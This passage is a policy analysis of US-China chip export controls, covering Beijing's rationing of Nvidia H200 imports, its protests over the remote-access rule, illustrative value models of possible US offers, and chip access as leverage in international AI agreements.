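The equipment request went to the Netherlands because the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines China most wants. Washington has since tried to close the gaps between its own equipment controls and those of its allies. A House committee advanced the MATCH Act, a bill to do this, shortly before the May summit, as Fudan University notes. An American promise not to press allies for tighter controls could therefore benefit Beijing even if Washington did not relax its own.

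The May and September summits produced a plan to reduce tariffs on $30 billion of goods, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or semiconductor controls. Negotiators may be starting with the issues that are easier to settle.

Taiwan differs from Beijing's other demands because American chips are no substitute for it. China claims the island, and Xi has warned that mistakes over it could set back the whole US-China relationship. Taiwan also complicates the chip offer, since TSMC makes the H200 there. Aidan Powers-Riggs of CSIS, a Washington think tank, argues in the DigiChina forum that Beijing can dismiss its reliance on Nvidia as temporary, but that depending on Taiwan is a reminder of how important the island has become. This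 may partly explain Beijing's reluctance about the H200, though regulators have given companies more practical reasons, and Chinese firms bought TSMC-made chips for years.

Beijing has been slow to fulfil its promises in these deals. By late November 2026 it was on course to meet its soybean pledge for the year, but had made only a fraction of its other promised farm purchases. Rare-earth shipments were still far below their level before the trade war. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, told Reuters that the Chinese had learned not to fulfil a promise all at once and would "do it step by step."

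### The protests

The strength of Chinese ministries' objections in November 2026 suggests that Beijing still cared about chip controls. On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued its rule on remote access, which requires licences for advanced chips going to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil. The next day foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the rule economic coercion and said it ran counter to what the two sides had agreed, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

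The commerce ministry went further, saying the rule departed from the consensus between the two presidents and threatening countermeasures if Washington persisted. It also asked the United States to return to settling differences through consultation. The full statement is in 每日经济新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就美商务部发布限制远程获取先进半导体相关措施答记者问* (2026), and Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) carried it in English.

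Guo was much milder the next day, when reporters asked about Nvidia's decision to stop shipping licensed chips to China. The contrast may mean that Beijing minds new government restrictions more than the loss of H200s. The remote-access rule threatens computing power that Chinese companies can use without bringing chips into the mainland, where they would compete with Huawei's. But a foreign ministry would in any case find it easier to criticize a government's rule than a company's commercial decision.

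Earlier complaints had been vaguer. In video calls with Bessent and Greer on 30 July and 6 November, He Lifeng expressed "serious concern" about recent American economic and trade restrictions. Neither Global Times' *Chinese vice premier holds candid, in-depth, constructive exchange in video call* (2026) nor Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026) mentions chips. The November call came ten days before the remote-access rule, so He Lifeng cannot have meant that rule unless American officials had told him it was coming.

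Chinese ministries protest many American policies, so retaliation is better evidence of how strongly Beijing objects to one. China retaliated against chip controls within a day in December 2024. But in November 2026, a week after its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, China instead extended the expiring suspension of the minerals ban.

The extended suspension of China's export controls on strategic metals runs from 28 November 2026 to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Zhou Mi, a researcher at a commerce ministry institute, called it a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility" in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). The extension lasts two months, compared with a year for the first suspension, and ends 17 days after the trade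 truce does. If the truce lapses, China can let the ban return without announcing a new one. China never suspended its ban on exports to American military users.

Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thinks preventing more controls is a high priority for China, which "needs to stop this spiral of additional export controls" (China Money Network, *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties*, 2026). On that view, Beijing held back from retaliating because it hoped Trump would restrain the officials who wanted to go further.

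### How much silence at a summit proves

Several analysts took the silence on chip controls in May as a sign that Beijing had lost interest in getting them lifted. Trivium China's *Chip export controls absent from China-US summit* (2026) argues that easing the controls is no longer a top priority because they push Chinese companies towards Chinese chips. On this account, officials will tolerate the existing controls as long as Washington does not suddenly escalate. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) is slightly more cautious, attributing the silence "in part" to reduced urgency.

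This argument fits finished chips well, since Beijing had spent months blocking the ones Washington allowed. It works less well for chip controls as a whole. Greer's statement covered all of them, including the controls on memory and equipment, which keep Huawei from making more Ascends. If Beijing's silence meant that it did not value relief, that would have to be true for memory too, which is hard to believe when Huawei was using up its stockpile.

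China's official summaries also leave out things it plainly cares about. The Shenzhen summary did not mention rare earths or the trade truce, although Beijing wanted the truce to continue. The omission of chips from a summary is therefore weak evidence that Beijing has little interest in looser controls. Suppose an observer thinks strong and weak interest are equally likely, and that a summary would omit chips 75% of the time if interest were strong and 90% of the time if it were weak. One omission would raise the probability of weak interest from 50% to only about 55%. Three would raise it to 63% if they were independent, but the same officials probably follow the same habits each time.

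Xi could also avoid asking for chips out of pride and for tactical reasons. His government tells Chinese companies that domestic chips are good enough and that American ones may be unsafe, so a request for more Nvidia chips would be embarrassing if it leaked. It would also show Trump where he could demand concessions. Vice Premier He Lifeng's negotiators could raise the subject at a lower level, where a refusal would attract less attention, and the reported request about memory chips roughly followed that pattern.

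Xi may also have expected Washington to relax the controls without getting anything in return. Washington allowed H20 sales again in July 2025 without a clear Chinese concession, and allowed H200 sales that December with no announced concession. Trump has since talked about selling Blackwell in a few years. Anyone negotiating with him could reasonably conclude that Nvidia's lobbying would be enough to get the controls relaxed. The new rule of November 2026 makes that less safe to assume, and if Xi had been relying on the lobbying, the rule might have led him to raise the issue in Shenzhen. But the rule was only three days old, and the two presidents were due to meet again in Miami in December.

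Beijing's ministries may disagree about what to ask for. In the DigiChina forum, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society describes a split between officials who want more computing power for AI companies and security officials who will accept American chips only as a stopgap. A government divided in this way might leave chips off the agenda because it had no agreed request for Xi to make, however much the chips were worth to Alibaba.

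## How much is relaxed access worth to Beijing, and which offers would it still value?

Alibaba and ByteDance would buy far more H200s than Beijing lets them have, and the companies and the government may both be judging their interests correctly. A company that buys an Nvidia chip gets most of the benefit. The government also has to consider what happens if Washington later cuts off supply, and what Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers lose when an order goes abroad.

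### What the state counts and companies leave out

The value of an offer to the Chinese state can be written as a simple sum:

Value = benefit of the extra computing − expected harm from a later cut-off − cost of orders lost by domestic makers

For Beijing, the benefit of access is what the chips add to China's economy and research, minus their price. The expected harm from a cut-off is its probability multiplied by the damage it would do. Chips already in Chinese data centres would normally keep running, so most of the damage would come from what companies could no longer get, such as repairs, chips to expand existing clusters, and replacements that run the same CUDA code. Buying Western chips also takes orders away from domestic makers, which lose revenue and customers who would have found faults in their chips.

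ByteDance has good reason to weigh the full benefit of buying Nvidia chips, but it would bear only part of the harm from a cut-off. Each large company that builds on Nvidia gives other developers more reason to write CUDA code and makes China as a whole more vulnerable to an American threat to stop sales. ByteDance is not charged for either effect. A cut-off would also hurt its Chinese competitors, so it would lose little ground to them. The orders that Chinese chipmakers lose matter even less to ByteDance, because the loss mostly affects Huawei and future buyers of its chips. Alibaba is a partial exception because it designs its own chips.

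Companies can also undervalue chips. When DeepSeek releases a model for free, other Chinese companies benefit without paying, so the state may value the chips used to train it more highly than DeepSeek does.

### A worked example

Suppose Washington offers three equal batches of chips. The numbers below are invented for illustration and use arbitrary units. The cost column combines the expected harm from a cut-off with the lost domestic orders.

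| Batch | Likely use | Benefit | Cost | Net value to the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Training the most advanced models | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Second | Other training and research | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Third | Inference | 3 | 8 | −5 |
| All three | | 19 | 15 | 4 |

Each additional batch of Western chips benefits Beijing less, because companies put the first chips to their best use. It also does more harm, because later batches do work that Huawei's Ascend chips could do and make the country more dependent on Western supply.

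Beijing takes two batches and refuses the third, so the right to buy is worth 9 to it (8 plus 1). An American negotiator who counted the gross benefit of 19 would value the offer at more than twice its worth to Beijing. If the deal obliged China to buy all three batches, it would be worth only 4, so a purchase pledge like those Washington seeks for soybeans would make a chip offer less attractive.

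A company that bore a fifth of the costs would see net values of 9.6, 5 and 1.4, so it would want all three batches. Chinese companies and their regulators disagree in roughly this way.

The example also shows why a larger allowance may be worth nothing. If China already has permission to buy two batches, permission to buy a third adds no value, because Beijing would refuse the third batch. Washington has licensed far more H200s than Beijing has let in, and about 600,000 are waiting in Hong Kong. Licensing another 100,000 would probably win no concession. Washington could threaten to withdraw the existing licences, but the stockpile would weaken that threat too.

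Beijing's July 2026 plan to admit a limited number of H200s for training looks much like taking the first batch and part of the second. Trivium China's *Beijing rations Nvidia H200 chips to its top AI firms* (2026) calls it a "just enough" approach. Companies could use the chips to process public data but not sensitive data such as customer information, which would limit the harm if the chips turned out to be insecure. Officials had thought along these lines since Trump's announcement. In December 2025 they saw any purchases as a temporary way to ease the shortage of training chips, which must not undermine self-sufficiency, according to Geopolitechs' *To Buy or Not to Buy?*.

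The quantities fit the example less well. While Ascends are scarce, importing an H200 takes few orders away from Huawei. A semiconductor consultant cited by Geopolitechs thought Chinese cloud companies needed at least 4 million AI chips, which would leave plenty of demand for domestic makers even if H200s came in. On these figures, Beijing had reason to admit many more H200s than the 50,000 or so that seem to have arrived. Either officials worry a great deal about orders several years from now and about a supply cut-off, or something other than this calculation is holding the chips back.

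### Four readings of the refusals

The day after Trump offered the H200, Trivium China (2025) wrote that the offer looked like a big concession but it was "not clear Beijing cares". Trivium went further after the May 2026 summit, as did MLex, which saw less urgency in Beijing about getting relief from the controls. If access is now worth little, we would expect Beijing not to ask for chips, to give nothing for them and to hardly react when it loses them. Beijing's silence about chips at the summits fits this, as does its mild response when Nvidia stopped shipping.

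But a government that did not care about access would have had no reason to set up an approval process for H200s, or to threaten countermeasures when Washington restricted rented computing. Beijing would also have had to change its mind remarkably fast. In June 2025, The Star's commentary *The China trade deal can't go soft on chips* (2025) still said that China wanted "few things more" than easier access to high-end semiconductors. Beijing may have lost interest mainly in the chips Washington was willing to sell.

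Lennart Heim, a researcher at the American think tank RAND, gave a different explanation in August 2025. He told Bloomberg, in an article carried by Advisor Perspectives, that Beijing seemed to be creating a "captive market sufficiently sized to absorb Huawei's supply" and letting imports meet the remaining demand. Wendy Chang of MERICS similarly called the H200 approvals a "reality check", because the top Chinese AI companies still needed Nvidia to keep pace. If this explanation is right, Beijing should be strictest about chips with close domestic substitutes, favour imports for training, and relax when shortages get worse. It has done the first two, and in September it signalled that it might allow the RTX Pro 5500, which suggests the third.

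This account overestimates how much Beijing would let in. Heim expected Beijing to keep allowing H20s "to meet actual demands", but sales of the chip soon collapsed. A year later, most H200s were stuck in Hong Kong despite the shortage on the mainland. If Beijing is importing only what domestic makers cannot supply, it is leaving most of the gap unfilled.

Refusing weak chips could also be a way to get better ones. HotHardware's *China Allegedy Issues De Facto Ban On NVIDIA H200 AI Chip Imports* suggested in early 2026 that the customs block might strengthen China's bargaining position. Beijing had reason to think this would work, since it had rejected the H20 in August 2025 and Washington then offered the H200 in December. The research firm Rhodium Group had noticed a similar incentive. Its *Back to the Future* calls the new American approach a "sliding scale", under which Washington relaxes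 its limits as Chinese chips improve. Beijing can then get better American chips by promoting its own.

Evidence for a deliberate tactic is weak, though. Bloomberg reported, in an article carried by Advisor Perspectives (2025), that American officials chose the H200 partly because they judged that Huawei's large systems offered comparable computing power. Huawei's progress may have influenced that choice more than Beijing's refusal did. If Beijing had been holding out for Blackwell, it would probably have asked for it at one of the three summits in 2026, but no account of them describes such a request. Beijing also began accepting some H200s that summer without being offered anything better.

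Disagreement inside China explains the reversals more easily. A representative of a Chinese cloud company told Caixin that the H200 was commercially the best option, while the well-known commentator Hu Xijin called the American offer a strategy to weaken China's motivation to make its own chips. Officials hear both arguments, and if ministries are divided in the same way, one would expect the halts, approvals and long delays seen in early 2026.

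Disagreement is hard to test as an explanation because almost any record would fit it. By itself, it also does not explain why nearly all the errors have gone in one direction. Beijing has repeatedly let in fewer chips than Washington allowed and companies wanted, and has never pushed a reluctant company to buy more.

Heim's account best explains which chips Beijing accepts and for what purpose. Disagreement may explain why so few arrive and why decisions take so long. So an American offer that fills a real gap, such as training chips, has some chance of success, but Chinese officials may not accept it quickly.

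### Do sales keep China dependent?

Nvidia and the Trump administration have argued that selling chips to China helps the United States even if Beijing gives nothing in return. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told senators that America benefits most when the world's AI infrastructure runs on American technology, as long as Americans get the best chips first and in larger numbers. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued that selling China "lagging" chips would take market share from Huawei, leaving it with less money and fewer customers to help it improve. The administration justified its choice of the H200 partly by pointing out that it was 18 months behind Nvidia's latest chips.

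*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that export controls give China a stronger economic incentive to build a supply chain free of American technology. If China succeeds, Washington loses the ability to influence Chinese AI through chips.

Resuming sales does not necessarily remove that incentive. Rhodium Group thinks that the dependence strategy was arguably viable before October 2022, but that Chinese developers have since learned to prepare for the next cut-off. They may buy Nvidia chips because CUDA is easier to use, but still support Huawei's software in case they are cut off again. China's leading party newspaper, the People's Daily, had also identified the American strategy before Washington offered the H200. ETO describes a July 2025 interview in the paper that warned that Nvidia uses CUDA to lock in its customers.

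American critics mostly object that the sales give away computing power. Biden administration officials estimated that losing the H20 would have made it three to six times more expensive for Chinese companies to run advanced AI models. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, called the H200 decision both a short-term and long-term concession, because Chinese firms would get better hardware at once and Beijing would expect similar treatment in later negotiations. Chris McGuire, who worked on the controls under President Biden, expects the American advantage to grow as leading models need more computing power, according to an interview with the journalist Sebastian Mallaby in The Wire China.

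Singer (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that by May 2026, models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades. This weakens the case for looser controls made in a Brookings commentary, which argued that AI progress had plateaued and so a few more chips would not help China reach superintelligence first.

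Beijing's refusals weaken the dependence argument more than they weaken the critics' argument. Nvidia can take market share from Huawei only if Chinese companies buy in large numbers, especially for inference, and Beijing protects that market. Sacks conceded within days of the H200 announcement that China was "rejecting our chips" to support Huawei. In the worked example, Beijing refuses the batch that would have cost domestic makers the most. Beijing still gets 16 of the 19 units of gross benefit and avoids 8 of the 15 units of cost.

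The critics can therefore still object that China takes the chips that help its best AI companies most, although the amount of computing power involved has been small so far. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) argues both that Washington gave away technology at the foundation of AI and that China doesn't want it. These two complaints are compatible only if Chinese companies want the chips and their government would rather limit them.

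Critics also worry that making H200s for China uses up scarce manufacturing capacity. According to IFP, another Washington think tank, Nvidia had made about 250,000 more of these chips by early March 2026, when it paused production to wait for Beijing and moved capacity to its next generation of chips for American customers. A clear refusal from Beijing would help American buyers, while a slow and uncertain approval process is worse for everyone because it leaves finished chips in storage.

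Some dependence on Nvidia may survive the refusals. If Beijing reserves imported chips for training, engineers at China's best AI companies will keep working with CUDA. Those companies could still find it hard to switch even if far fewer Chinese companies depend on Nvidia overall. DeepSeek's plans for a large Ascend cluster suggest that even this dependence may not last.

### Comparing the offers

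The same sum can be used to compare other offers. The ranking below is a judgement based on what Beijing has asked for and which shortages limit Chinese AI companies, and none of its values are measured.

| Offer | Main benefit | Risk if supply stops | Who loses domestic orders | Likely value to Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment | More and better Chinese chips for years | Machines need foreign parts and servicing | Toolmakers such as Naura and AMEC | Highest |
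| High-bandwidth memory | More Ascends within months | Low if Huawei can stockpile | CXMT | High, especially now |
| Newest Nvidia chips | Faster training of leading models | More dependence on CUDA | Huawei, mainly in later years | Moderate to high for a limited number |
| Rented computing abroad | Training without imports | Access can end at once | Huawei and other chipmakers | Moderate |
| More H200s | Little beyond existing licences | More dependence on CUDA | Huawei | Close to zero |
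| Lasting guarantee of supply | Makes another offer more reliable | Depends on who can break it | Depends on what it covers | Little by itself |

Beijing would value equipment and memory most because they help China make chips, which is the purpose of the self-reliance policy. Memory would help sooner, because Huawei is short of it and could put it straight into its Ascend chips. Equipment takes longer to install but can produce chips for many years. Importing either would take some orders from Chinese suppliers, so Beijing would probably want the most advanced foreign products and protect the market for simpler ones.

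Washington has the opposite preferences. Rhodium Group distinguishes "foundational" controls, such as those on equipment, which are meant to slow Chinese chip production, from "transactional" controls, which Washington imposes and relaxes to bargain. It expected the Trump administration to keep the equipment controls even while allowing more Nvidia chip sales. An administration trying to take customers from Huawei would have little reason to help Huawei make more chips.

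The two governments' positions are closer on the newest chips and on rented computing. Blackwell chips would fill a gap that Huawei does not expect to close until late 2028, though Beijing would probably still ration them. Each of the first tens of thousands, which could go to companies training the best models, would be worth much more to Beijing than the millionth.

Rented computing power matters a great deal to companies such as Moonshot, but it is less attractive to the state because Washington can end access immediately. It also competes with domestic chips, since the November 2026 restriction pushed large companies towards Chinese suppliers. Beijing objected to the restriction anyway, so it may have valued the computing power more than the extra orders for those suppliers. It may also have objected on the principle that Washington should stop adding controls.

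### The discount for promises Washington can revoke

In 2025, Washington blocked H20 sales to China and then allowed them again within a few months, which showed Chinese officials how quickly American policy can change. The Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership* called the H200 decision that December the latest "pendulum swing". Congress or the next president could reverse the policy again.

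Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecoms commentator, has argued that the United States can approve sales today and ban them tomorrow, according to Geopolitechs. The state-run Economic Daily wrote in December 2025 that temporary loosening could not repair the lack of trust, ETO reports. A commentator quoted by Asia Times said that Chinese companies may buy foreign chips but must keep supporting domestic makers because the next round of controls will come.

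Suppose Washington promises five years of chip sales, and each year's sales are worth 2 units to Beijing, for a total of 10. If Washington revoked the promise, Beijing would also lose 3 units once, because companies would have to change their plans and software. With a 10% chance of revocation at the start of each year, Beijing gets 3.7 years of sales on average and faces a 41% chance of a cut-off, so the promise is worth about 6.1 units. With a 30% chance each year, it gets only 1.9 years of sales on average and faces an 83% chance of a cut-off, and the value falls to about 1.4 units.

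These numbers are also invented, but they show that a moderate risk of reversal can remove most of a long promise's value. They also suggest that Beijing should prefer goods it can receive immediately. Memory stacks delivered now are worth more to it than a promise to sell the same number over five years.

Washington could try to make its promise of chip access harder to break. Congress could write the promise into law, though a later Congress could repeal it, or the contract could require the United States to pay compensation if it revoked access. Chinese buyers could also receive several years' supply at the start. That would remove most of the discount Beijing applies for the risk of revocation, but Washington would then have no future shipments to withhold if Beijing broke its side of the deal.

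A guarantee might instead be built into the hardware. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers adding a security processor that could prove how the chip had been used and enforce agreed rules. If two blocs did not trust each other, each could make its own version of the processor, and the chip would work only when the two gave matching outputs. Neither bloc could then use a backdoor in its own processor to get round the rules. In Aarne and Petrie's example, this raises the extra cost from 5% to 10% of the chip's price.

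This design would ease the fear of hidden access, but perhaps not so much the fear of being cut off. If a mismatch locks the chip, one side could still stop the other's machines by rigging a processor to fail. The design also can't guarantee that Washington will keep selling chips after the first ones are delivered.

### Chip access as a reward in an AI agreement

Several proposals for international AI agreements depend on controlling who can get chips. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) suggests that member countries regulate dangerous AI, share the benefits of AI, and deny chips and cloud computing to countries that do not comply. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which only countries that accept safeguards could get the most advanced chips. Mallaby told The Wire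 China that loosening the controls could be a "sweetener" for a US-China agreement to keep dangerous models away from criminals and terrorists.

Access to Western AI chips could be very attractive to a country with no chip industry. China is the hardest case because it has been working to make that access unnecessary. O'Keefe noted in 2024 that China was trying to build an independent semiconductor industry. The threat of exclusion is still serious while Chinese companies need foreign chips to train their best models, but it will weaken if Huawei keeps to its schedule.

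Chip access is an especially poor reward for limiting AI training, because the limit makes the chips less useful. In the worked example, Beijing gets most of its value from the first batch, which it uses to train the most advanced models. If an agreement halved the benefit of that batch, from 10 to 5, the right to buy would be worth 4 instead of 9. Chip access conflicts less with commitments to test models or report accidents, since a company can do both and still use all its chips.

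An agreement would also have to cover the chips that China makes. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals, of which three include export controls on AI chips and seven would keep a register of where chips are. They argue that inspectors can track new chips today because so few companies make the key parts, and that production should stop at any factory inspectors cannot track. For China, that would mean admitting inspectors to SMIC and Huawei's other suppliers. Beijing seems unlikely to accept this in exchange for a few hundred thousand H200s. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only whether such measures are technically feasible and do not address sovereignty.

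Imported chips could come with some monitoring. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe ways to check where exported chips are, who uses them and for what purpose. They suggest that the same methods could later help monitor AI agreements. But if Beijing keeps imports small, these checks will cover only a small part of China's computing power.

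Some American specialists reject trading chip access for cooperation on AI safety. Singer says the Chinese delegates came to the two governments' first AI talks, in Geneva in 2024, mainly to get export controls lifted. He thinks Washington was right to refuse "chips for safety" then and should refuse again. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want the two sides to use the talks to share technical knowledge, with neither making concessions in return. McGuire would go further and tighten the controls during talks, because he believes a larger American lead would give Washington more influence over AI rules. Paul Triolo replies, in Domino Theory's survey of the debate, that publicly trying to hold China back will make technical cooperation on safety harder.

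The Geneva talks suggest that Beijing valued chip relief more in 2024, when Washington would not offer it, than it values H200s now. Beijing has since agreed to AI talks without getting chips. Washington therefore has little reason to make concessions for more talks, and would do better to save any valuable offer for a commitment that Beijing would otherwise refuse, such as inspections.

Supplying memory in instalments would suit that purpose better than a long-term promise of Nvidia chips. Washington could release a few months' supply after each successful inspection, so neither government would lose more than one instalment if the other cheated. But Huawei would use the memory to build more Ascend chips, so each instalment would give inspectors more chips to find and count.
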